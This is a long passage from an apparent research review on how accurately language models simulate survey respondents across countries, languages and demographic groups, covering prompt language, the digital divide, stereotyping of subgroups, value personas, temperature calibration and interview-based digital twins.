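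| Model | Local language only | Local language and country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the same scale, but in three of the four models the net shift was away from the answers of people who speak that language. The prompts in the last column also asked the model to predict someone else's answer instead of giving its own, so the country label may not account for all of the improvement.

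Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether answers in many languages preserve the differences between nations. They asked GPT-4o-mini, in the languages interviewers had used in each country, how justifiable 13 actions were, from cheating on taxes to abortion. They asked each question ten times per language, averaged the answers and weighted each language by its share of interviews.

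The model's answers varied between languages, but not in the way that opinion varies between the populations who speak them. Its answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model made WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries look more alike than they are, mainly because its answers about personal matters such as divorce and homosexuality clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, it exaggerated the differences between countries.

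The language of a prompt can also change the political slant of the longer texts a model writes. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had two American and two Chinese models write about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts per model in matching English and Chinese versions. On issues concerning China, the share of wholly favourable texts rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese for DeepSeek-V3, and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Across all issues, stances differed slightly more between the two languages than between American and Chinese models (average divergences of 0.066 and 0.056).

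Lim and Röttger did not compare the texts with public opinion, so their results cannot show in which language the models are more accurate. Chinese text online includes a lot of state media, and a model could reproduce its tone without reproducing what Chinese people think. All four models also wrote wholly favourable texts about American issues more often in Chinese, which suggests that part of the change was a general loss of neutrality.

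### When the prompt also names the country

Pollsters normally tell the model which country it is predicting, so a useful test of language is whether a local-language prompt improves on an English one with the same country label. The best evidence that it does comes from Liu and colleagues, who used official World Values Survey translations for ten countries and eight languages. They tested eight models with three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that asked the model to pretend to be from the country, and one that also gave five examples of the country's real answers. Switching from English to the local language brought the predicted distributions closer to the human ones in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of country, model and prompt.

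Prompting in the local language improved accuracy modestly. When prompts named a country but included no examples, the average score rose from 0.836 to 0.859 for China and from 0.861 to 0.877 for Germany, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With these prompts, GPT-5, the most accurate model overall, rose only from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and stayed at 0.913 for Germany. If other strong models behave the same way, the language of the prompt may matter less once a model can make good use of a country label. However, the evidence is mixed, because GPT-5 gained about 0.02 from the local language for Germany when the prompt included examples of real answers.

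Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier tests, including the one by Durmus and colleagues, were weakened by inferring opinions from next-token probabilities. In their own test, they instead asked models to state a percentage for each answer. But they also used newer models and official translations, so asking for percentages may not be the main reason their result differed.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found smaller benefits from prompts in the local language with four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies found everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in various situations. With English prompts, the correlation between the estimated and real averages across societies was only 0.23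 to 0.33, and the estimates had less than half the real spread between societies. For a subset of 16 societies and 30 situations, prompts in the local language raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a five-point range. They also increased the spread, though not to its real size.

Larger predicted differences between societies are an improvement only if they match real ones. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The additional differences matched the real ones better in two models but not in the other two. The human benchmark came mostly from students, so it does not represent whole populations. However, in a separate test with GPT-5, asking the model to predict students specifically made little difference.

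Other tests found no consistent benefit. In the comparison of Chile and the United States, Abeliuk and colleagues found that Spanish prompts improved some models and made others worse, and that the best prompt for one question could do badly on another. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that Chinese prompts helped most models predict Chinese respondents' views on capitalism but did not improve predictions in general. In the European election study, national-language prompts mostly made turnout predictions worse.

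Native-language prompts improve predictions in some cases and worsen them in others, and the average gains in the largest recent tests are small. None of the tests shows that translation closes the gap between well-predicted and badly predicted countries. A pollster should try both languages on questions with known human answers, and keep the country label in the prompt either way.

The evidence is weakest for the languages with the least text. Liu and colleagues included no African or South Asian language. Vicario and colleagues used Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and others, but did not compare these prompts with English ones for the same countries. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Hindi prompts naming India brought all four models closer to Indian opinion, by 0.03 to 0.11. But they did not test an English prompt that also named India, so the gain may come entirely from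 naming the country.

### One language, many countries

The method used by Vicario and colleagues gives the same prediction for every country surveyed only in Arabic, because an Arabic prompt does not indicate whether the respondent lives in Egypt, Morocco or Iraq. The dozen Latin American countries and territories surveyed only in Spanish also share a single prediction, so the method cannot capture any real difference between Chileans and Bolivians.

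Adding the country label does not necessarily restore such differences. In the survey behind the study by Eriksson and colleagues, respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation differences could not affect the comparison. None of the four models reproduced the real difference between the two countries, in English or Arabic. The models' knowledge of the two societies seems to be the more likely problem, though this test covered only two countries.

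It is also often unclear which language counts as native. Egyptians speak Egyptian Arabic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues used the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents. They expect the dialect to work better if the model has seen enough of it, but did not test this. Some Egyptians also write online in English, so English text can contain Egyptian opinions. In Nigeria, according to figures Vicario and colleagues compiled, 55% of World Values Survey interviews were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo. Nigerians interviewed in English probably differ from those interviewed in Hausa in region, religion and schooling, so changing the language may lead a model to predict the opinions of a different group of Nigerians.

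Countries with two widely used survey languages offer a way to separate these effects. In Kazakhstan, 53% of the interviews were in Kazakh and 47% in Russian. A researcher could ask a model about both groups in both languages, always naming Kazakhstan and stating which language the respondent speaks. If Russian prompts moved the predictions for both groups towards opinion in Russia, the language would be acting as a second, misleading country label. If each language improved predictions only for its speakers, that would be much better evidence that the model had learned something from their writing.

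## Groups within a country that the model misses

A language model can predict a country's average opinion well and still predict the opinions of some groups within it badly. If the digital divide causes these errors, they should be largest for people who write little of the text that models learn from. Tests in the United States and Canada have found larger errors for people with less education and lower incomes, which fits this explanation. But American tests have also found large errors for Republicans, which the explanation doesn't account for, since Republicans write a lot online.

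### From a population to the training text

An opinion reaches the training text only if the person who holds it goes online and writes it down, and a developer then collects the page. Each of these steps leaves out a larger share of some groups than of others.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet.

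| Group | Share using the internet in 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| All other ages | 74% |

These are worldwide figures, so they do not measure the divide within any one country. Rural people are more likely than urban people to live in poor countries, which probably accounts for part of the 19-point difference between them. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, so few people are offline because they lack a signal. Price is a more common obstacle. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

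The imbalance between men and women arises mostly among people who are already online. Men make up about 52% of internet users, according to the ITU, but 84% of English Wikipedia's editors. Von der Heyde and colleagues note that people who post online are also usually more interested in politics and more polarised than others. Online discussions tend to reduce complicated disagreements to two camps. People with mild or mixed views may therefore be missing from the training text even if they have a fast connection and a university degree.

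Developers then select from what people have written. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a filter that favoured web pages resembling sources it considered good, including Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a filter of this kind to American high-school newspapers and found that it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. This is direct evidence of social bias in the selection of text, but the study did not test whether that bias makes predictions of opinion worse.

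The amount of training text that comes from group g is the product of these steps,

T_g = N_g × a_g × w_g × c_g,

where N_g is the number of people in the group, a_g the share who are online, w_g the average amount each of them writes, and c_g the share of that writing that developers collect. Suppose half of an invented country's people live in towns and half in villages, and they are online at the worldwide urban and rural rates of 82% and 63%. If everyone online wrote the same amount and developers collected all of it, villagers would supply 43% of the text. If villagers wrote half as much and developers collected half as large a share of it, they would supply only 16%. Internet access figures alone can thus greatly understate how unequal the training text is.

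Even 16% could be a lot of text in a large country, and a model does not need equal amounts from two groups to learn what each thinks. How much it needs is unknown, so having less text from one group does not necessarily make the model less accurate for that group.

### German voters without a party

Von der Heyde and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's predictions for the 2017 German election with survey data, both for subgroups and for the whole electorate. The personas they used included demographic details, party affiliation and views on prominent issues such as immigration. GPT-3.5 captured the tendencies of typical groups of voters, such as those attached to a party, but missed the many considerations behind other individuals' votes.

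This pattern could come from the training text, since committed partisans write more about politics than people who decide at the last minute. A simpler explanation, which also applies to the early American results, is that a partisan's persona already contains most of the answer. Comparing how well GPT-3.5 and a regression predict voters who have no party would help to separate the two explanations. If the regression did much better, the personas must have contained useful information that GPT-3.5 failed to use.

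Relying on party loyalty to predict votes is especially limiting in Germany, where fewer voters are now loyal to a party. Class and religion also predict votes less well than they once did, while attitudes on social and cultural questions matter more. A model that has learned about voting mainly from strong partisans would therefore be accurate for a shrinking share of the electorate.

The overall tilt towards the Greens and the Left party also has more than one possible cause. Their voters may write a disproportionate share of German political text, or post-training may have given GPT-3.5 a left-wing lean. A lack of information about the 2017 result is not a good explanation for the wrong totals, because the result had been public for years when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

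### Which Americans the models predict worst

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made the first broad comparison of social groups, using questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to compare several models' answers with those of 60 groups in the United States. When the models were not given a persona, their answers differed from a typical group's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. The groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly included widowed people and people aged 65 and over. Both groups use the internet less than average, which seemed a plausible reason for the poor match.

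*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's own test of synthetic surveys, which used digital twins, synthetic respondents modelled on individual people. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Four months earlier, Kennedy had said that synthetic polls have trouble representing Republicans, in an interview covered by *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). She added that they can stereotype demographic groups and understate disagreement.

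A general lean to the left could explain the model's errors about Republicans, but it less obviously explains its errors about Black adults, most of whom vote for Democrats. The model may be giving Black Democrats the opinions of typical white Democrats, who are more liberal on some social questions. If so, both errors would come from the model inferring too much from party and too little from everything else.

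The polling company Verasight has published error figures for similar tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the failure of synthetic ones. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents* gives these average errors:

| Respondents | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |

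The error for each party was much larger than the overall error because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall figure. Democrats had the largest error in this test, although Pew singled out Republicans, so the party that a synthetic sample predicts least accurately may depend on the system and the questions. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

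Verasight's first test, in 2025, also had larger errors for subgroups than for the whole population. According to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the error on frequently asked political questions was within four points for the whole population, but averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest.

Chance explains some of the difference, because a survey that includes few members of a group measures their opinion imprecisely. If n people answer a question and the true share of "yes" is p, the survey misses that share by an average of about

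0.8 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

When p is 50%, the average sampling error is 1.3 points for a group of 1,000 people and 5.6 points for a group of 50. Even a perfect prediction for the smaller group would appear to be wrong by that much on average. An error of 30 points is far too large to come from sampling alone unless the group had only a handful of members.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) provides the broadest evidence on disadvantaged groups. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

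The models' predictions for the groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, the baseline that Imam's specially trained model beat. A persona's group details can therefore add more error than information.

A model can be less accurate for minorities without knowing less about them. If it predicts the national average for everyone, its error for group g is

|h_g − h̄| = (1 − s_g) × |h_g − h_rest|,

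where h_g is the group's real share of "yes", h̄ the national share, h_rest the share among everyone else, and s_g the group's share of the population. Suppose 60% of a majority supports a law but only 30% of a minority does, and the minority is a tenth of the population. The average is 57%, which is off by 3 points for the majority and by 27 for the minority. The minority has the larger error simply because it is small.

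Predicting the average opinion can explain part of the result for racial minorities, but it fits the result for education less well. If "less education" means having no university degree, the group includes most American adults, so predicting the average should produce smaller errors for them than for graduates. Larger errors would suggest that the model's default opinions resemble those of educated people. The argument is weaker if "less education" means having left school without a diploma, since few adults have done so.

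### How a group becomes a stereotype

Synthetic samples can make the members of a group too alike, an error researchers usually call flattening. They can also exaggerate the differences between groups, and flattening can cause this second error.

Take two invented groups of equal size and a model that gives each persona the commonest answer in its group.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
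| Real support for a law | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Predicted support | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The model has erased all disagreement within each group, and a 15-point difference between the groups has become 100 points. Yet the national total is off by only 2.5 points, and the spread ratio for the whole population is almost exactly 1. The total variance of opinion is the sum of two parts,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]),

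where Y is a person's answer and G the group. The first part is disagreement within groups and the second is the difference between their averages. In the example, the second part has grown by as much as the first has shrunk. Researchers therefore need to calculate the spread ratio within each group as well as for the country.

Smith and colleagues found both errors in Pew's test. The predictions exaggerated differences between groups and, on some questions, gave nearly everyone the same answer. A model that gives its best guess for each person would produce both errors.

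Models can also understate the differences between groups. In Verasight's test, the model pulled each party's answers towards an even split, which made the parties look more alike than they are. Ratto found both exaggeration and understatement, depending on the subject, and the models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions, they erased real differences in experience, such as access to services. They also exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

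Understating the differences between groups could do particular harm in health or employment policy. Suppose 80% of well-off people and 50% of poor people can see a doctor within a week, and the model predicts 75% for both. An official who used the prediction would see a minor general problem and no reason to spend money on poor neighbourhoods. Exaggerating differences would be more harmful in a report on political attitudes, where it could suggest a conflict between men and women that hardly exists. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites an example in which models exaggerated gender differences in opinion about the harms of misinformation.

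In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models can misportray a group because most text online does not state its author's race, sex or age. When a phrase such as "a blind woman" appears, the author is often someone else writing about blind women, so a model given this phrase in a persona may reproduce what outsiders think of the group. They also argue that models can flatten a group, because training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours the group's most common view over its less common ones. They tested four models against 3,200 people with 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems.

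The argument about outsiders is more convincing. Next-token training need not flatten a group's views, because a model scores best when it gives every continuation, including rare ones, its true probability. Random sampling would then preserve minority views. The loss of diversity more likely comes from taking only the most probable answer, or from post-training. Misportrayal would remain even with perfect sampling, because the probabilities would reflect the group's reputation, much as a country label brings out the country's reputation.

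### Rare combinations

People belong to several groups at once, and some combinations are uncommon. A survey of 1,000 Americans might include 120 Black respondents, of whom perhaps a dozen are Republicans. That is too few for a reliable estimate, so pollsters hope to supplement them with synthetic respondents.

Shor and colleagues tested this idea with 18 models, from very small ones to large commercial ones. They compared the models' predictions with responses to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, on a wide range of policies. All the models did better than random guessing, and the larger ones were generally more accurate, but accuracy fell substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Newer models did not improve on older ones enough to suggest that the problem will soon disappear.

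The models relied heavily on party on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. Relying on party works for people whose views match their party's, but for a Black Republican it produces the opinion of a typical Republican, who is white. If 30% of white Republicans and 60% of Black Republicans supported a programme against discrimination, a prediction based only on party would be close to 30% for both. Adding the person's race to the persona would help only if the model captured how the views of Black and white Republicans differ. The average difference between Black and white Americans would not be enough, because it partly reflects that most Black voters are Democrats.

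Pollsters already have a method for small groups, called multilevel regression and poststratification. It combines the few answers from a group with patterns in larger ones, and then weights the estimates by each group's share of the population. In simplified form, the estimate for a small group is

ĥ_g = λ × y_g + (1 − λ) × z_g,

where y_g is the average among the group's own respondents, z_g is a prediction from larger groups, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of respondents. With a dozen Black Republicans, λ might be 0.25, so their own answers would count for a quarter of the estimate. An ordinary synthetic sample has no respondents from the group, which amounts to setting λ to 0. If party dominates the prediction, nothing pulls the estimate back towards what Black Republicans actually think.

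The method for small groups also depends on assumptions and can fail when a group differs from larger ones in an unexpected way, but its estimates don't depend on how someone phrases a persona. Shor and colleagues found that changing the order of the facts in a persona could move a national estimate by ten points or more. A difference of that size between a model's estimates for two rare groups could therefore come from the prompt alone.

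Smaller models that run on a researcher's own computer did well on the answers they were most confident in. Keeping only those answers would probably raise accuracy, but it could make the problem of rare groups worse. If a model is most confident about people who fit a party stereotype, discarding its less confident answers would remove many of the people whose views are hard to guess.

### How much the digital divide explains

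None of these studies compares accuracy between people who use the internet and people who don't, or between people who post and people who only read. The link between the digital divide and accuracy is therefore mostly inferred from two separate findings, that disadvantaged people write less of the text online and that models predict their opinions less accurately. Ratto's results come closest to a test of this link, because income, education and employment are all related to internet use, but all three are also related to health, trust in institutions and much else that could make opinions harder to predict.

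Researchers could run a direct test with existing survey data. The European Social Survey, for example, asks people how often they use the internet. A researcher could leave that answer out of the personas and compare the model's error for users and non-users of the same age, education, income and type of residence. A regression scored on the same people would show whether non-users are harder to predict by any method. The sample would have to come from a survey that reaches people offline, since an online panel would exclude non-users.

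The existing results are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the hypothesis, that accuracy depends on how much a group writes. Republicans do not lack internet access. Women are greatly outnumbered among Wikipedia's editors, but Ratto did not find that they were predicted worse overall. Errors can also be large where almost everyone is online, as in the South Korean results.

*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection to the idea that models mainly repeat the views of the people who write most. It found that the models' answers varied too little on each subject and that the direction of the error changed unpredictably from one subject to the next. If the idea were right, a model's answers should resemble those of the same social group on every subject. Ratto also found that models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the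 same question, which is similar evidence because these models probably learned from much of the same web text.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is compatible with these results. Where a model has little text from a group, it may rely on assumptions that vary by model and subject. Its errors would then be larger for groups that write little, but they would not consistently shift its predictions towards the opinions of groups that write more. This would fit Ratto's results for poorer and less educated people, but would not explain the errors for Republicans.

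If Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson are right that models learn about groups largely from outsiders, getting more people online would not be enough to fix the errors. A villager's posts about bus fares and feed prices would add to the training text, but unless they show that their author lives in a village, the model is unlikely to draw on them when prompted to answer as a villager.

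## Changing the prompt

A researcher can put information about villagers into the prompt, even though they cannot add villagers' posts to a model's training text. This needs no retraining, so it works with any model. The information can take as little effort to collect as the name of a country, or as much as a two-hour interview with every person in the sample.

### Naming the country

Researchers call it cultural prompting when they tell a model to answer as someone from a particular country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tried it for 107 countries and territories. They later extended the study to five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o from May 2024. The models answered ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular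 values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. Tao and colleagues measured cultural bias as the distance on this map,

d = √[(xₘ − xₕ)² + (yₘ − yₕ)²],

where (xₘ, yₘ) is the position of the model's answers and (xₕ, yₕ) is the position of the country's people.

Without a country label, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Adding the label reduced the distance for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives GPT-4o's average distance, its distance from Jordan, which was the furthest away without the label, and its distance from four of the five places where the label increased the distance most.

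| Country or territory | Distance without the label | Distance with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable. GPT-4o already answered almost exactly like Finns, so nearly any change would have moved it away from them, while its match with Jordanians had plenty of room to improve. But the label left GPT-4o much closer to Jordanians than to Finns, the reverse of the usual accuracy gap. Cultural prompting therefore reduces the average error and also changes which countries have the large errors. A pollster cannot assume that a model will predict a country well when prompted just because its default answers resemble that country's.

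The map can also understate a model's errors. It condenses ten answers into two coordinates, so errors on different questions can cancel out, and it ignores disagreement within countries.

Later studies found similar partial gains. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used another set of cultural dimensions to test eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on six countries. The label moved seven of the eight models closer to the intended culture, but the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) replaced hand-written labels with prompts that a program had optimised to reduce the distance from survey results. The optimised prompts did better in most settings, but the program needs survey results from a country to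 measure whether a prompt is improving.

Adding the label and naming the ends of the answer scale both take almost no effort. Wang found that the label can make the ranking of countries worse if the prompt doesn't name the ends of the scale.

### Adding demographics and attitudes

Age, education and income are the next easiest details to add to a prompt, since censuses record them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models answer 31 World Values Survey questions as each of about 2,350 Americans, once with eight demographic facts about the person and once with none. Adding the facts lowered the share of correct answers from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 and raised it from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen 3. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

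Accuracy for the roughly 500 people on low incomes rose by 1.9 points with Llama 2 and 1.6 with Qwen 3, and for the 45 people with the least education it rose by 3.3 and 2.4 points. Llama 2 became slightly less accurate for people with higher education. These changes narrowed the gaps, but none was statistically significant, and Taday Morocho and colleagues stress that the largest shifts in either direction were in the smallest groups. Someone who adds demographics to help a small group could easily make predictions for that group worse without noticing.

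Demographics add little accuracy even with a leading model, not just with an old one like Llama 2 or a small one like this version of Qwen 3. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, predicted the answers of 1,052 Americans to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey. In the 2026 version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, demographic personas gave the right answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the sample's most common answer. In a test on 200 of the participants, the demographic personas' answers matched those of the person they represented 61% of the time and those of a persona with no personal information 75% of the time.

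Adding political attitudes to the prompt helps more, and the European election predictions were less accurate without them. But obtaining these attitudes requires a survey or something more expensive, as does every addition discussed below.

### Describing people by their values

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, built personas from the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They first had a language model turn each possible answer into a sentence about a person that starts with "You". The sentence had to suggest that answer and little else, because a person who opposes homosexuality, for example, does not necessarily hold conservative views on other subjects. Sentences that allowed inferences about other views produced larger errors.

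The researchers then drew real respondents from the target country's World Values Survey sample and combined the sentences that matched each respondent's ten answers. To simulate Moldova, they drew Moldovans, so the mix of personas followed the mix of values in Moldova. The model read each persona together with a new question and assigned a probability to every permitted answer. Averaging over N personas gave the prediction for the country,

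P(r | q) = (1/N) × Σ p(r | q, πₙ),

where r is an answer, q is the question and πₙ is the nth persona. This has the same structure as the sum that turns individual votes into a national result, with measured values in place of demographic backgrounds. The model no longer has to guess what Moldovans value. It only has to work out what a person with certain values would think about something else.

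Abels and colleagues tested the method on 35 other questions from the survey, in ten countries and territories. Nine were at the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, and the tenth was Britain, as a typical WEIRD country. The 12 models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Prompts with only a country label or demographics worked fairly well for Britain and much worse for countries that contribute little training text. Value personas produced smaller errors than these prompts for most combinations of model and country. Predictions improved most for countries such as Ghana, where they had been worst, and this narrowed the gap between countries.

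Adding nationality made a large difference to a demographic persona but only a modest one to a value persona. Measured values apparently give the model much of the information it would otherwise take from a country's reputation. However, a sentence on whether the person values self-expression over material security improved predictions only for some countries, such as Japan and Sweden, and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

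The test probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the personas and the human benchmark come from the same interviews and some of the questions are closely related. For example, one of the ten values is the importance of God in a person's life, and one of the questions to predict is the importance of religion. Abels and colleagues also compared value personas only with other prompts. A regression predicting the new answers from the ten values, estimated in other countries, would show how much the language model adds to the survey data.

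### Restoring the spread of opinion

Value personas made the predicted answers more varied, but still much less so than human answers. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, T, which makes unlikely answers more likely. Each probability pₖ is replaced with a new one proportional to pₖ^(1/T). At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at a very high T all answers become almost equally likely.

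Raising the temperature makes the answers on a five-point scale closer to equally likely, which tends to pull their average towards 3, whatever the population thinks. This does little harm where opinion is evenly divided, but it can badly distort the prediction for a population that mostly agrees or mostly disagrees.

Abels and colleagues correct this with a second factor,

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ),

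where rₖ is the position of answer k on the scale and qₖ is its new probability. A positive β shifts probability towards the higher answers and a negative β towards the lower ones. For any T, a computer can find the β that restores the original average.

Suppose a model gives the five answers, from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5), the probabilities in the first row of this table.

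| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 9% | 16% | 49% | 25% | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| T = 2 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 3.60 | 1.16 |
| T = 2, β = 0.226 | 2.7% | 10.1% | 16.9% | 37.1% | 33.2% | 3.88 | 1.06 |

At T = 2, each probability becomes its square root: 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so dividing them by 2 gives the second row. The answers are more spread out, but the average has dropped by 0.28. Multiplying the second row by exp(0.226 × k) and rescaling it to 100% gives the third row. Its average is

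1 × 0.027 + 2 × 0.101 + 3 × 0.169 + 4 × 0.371 + 5 × 0.332 = 3.88,

the same as at the start, and its standard deviation is about 16% larger than the original. If the standard deviation among real people were 1.2, the spread ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.89.

In the tests by Abels and colleagues, calibration brought the predicted distributions much closer to the human ones. It does not improve the average, so if the model's average for Ghana is wrong, the calibrated prediction has the same wrong average. The method also works only for ordered answers, not for a choice of party. Choosing T requires human data. For each question, the researchers fitted T to the human answers to all the other questions.

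### Earlier answers and interviews

A prompt can contain nearly all of a person's survey answers instead of ten values. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) built personas for respondents in France, Germany and Spain from a European survey of people over 50. Each persona contained about 175 of the respondent's own answers, and the model predicted an answer left out of the persona. On average across 15 questions, it predicted 28% of answers wrongly, compared with 42% when the persona contained only seven demographic facts.

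The improvement was smaller for individuals. On 11 of the 15 questions, a random forest trained on other respondents' answers to the same question predicted individual answers better than these detailed personas did. Detailed personal records also limit the choice of model. The survey's privacy rules prohibited sending the data to a commercial provider, so the researchers ran a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 on their own computers.

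Models can also be too accurate on questions of knowledge. Garzón and colleagues asked what €2,000 would be worth after two years at 10% interest. With demographic personas, the model almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, while many real respondents made mistakes or did not know. Adding the earlier answers reduced this unrealistic accuracy without eliminating it. The error is probably largest for people with little schooling, and officials who use the prediction could miss these people's need for financial advice.

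Park and colleagues collected much richer material. An AI interviewer spoke with each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also completed surveys and took them again two weeks later. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview and withheld each answer they wanted to predict.

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
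|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Earlier survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| (Participants' own answers two weeks later) | 79.5% |

People do not always give the same answer twice, so 79.5% is a more sensible target than 100%. Predictions from interviews alone reached 87% of that figure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the original version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reached 85%. Two years of progress in language models therefore seem to have mattered less than the contents of the prompt.

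The combined prompt also raised the spread ratio from 0.70 to 0.87 and narrowed most of the gaps between groups. This table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst predicted groups. The last column gives the same difference for the participants' self-consistency.

| Groups divided by | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
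|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The remaining gaps by ideology, education and income are no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answer, so little of the remaining inequality may come from the model itself. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. The sample also included only about 24 people who had not finished high school, the group that matters most for the result on education. They made up 2.3% of participants, against a target of 10.6%. All of the interviews were with Americans and in English.

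Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might work almost as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. With bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts, accuracy was 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from what people say rather than their wording. After collecting the data, several of the researchers founded companies that simulate people with AI.

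### When the population has not been surveyed

The prompts that work best need recent answers from individual members of a population, so they may mostly benefit countries that already have good polls.

This objection is weaker for countries than for groups within them. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart have asked the ten value questions in more than 100 countries and territories, including Ghana and Jordan, so researchers can build value personas for many places that have no regular polls. But a national sample may include only a few members of a small minority.

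A small survey may be enough, since Abels and colleagues found that the error falls quickly with the first personas and then levels off. Each persona supplies a probability for every answer, which is more informative than a single vote. If the average predictions for different personas have a standard deviation of s, drawing N personas at random adds an error of about

s / √N.

If the standard deviation s of the personas' answers is half a point on a five-point scale, averaging 25 personas gives a standard error of 0.1 points, and averaging 400 gives 0.025. Both averages still contain the model's systematic errors, so the additional personas may not be worth running.

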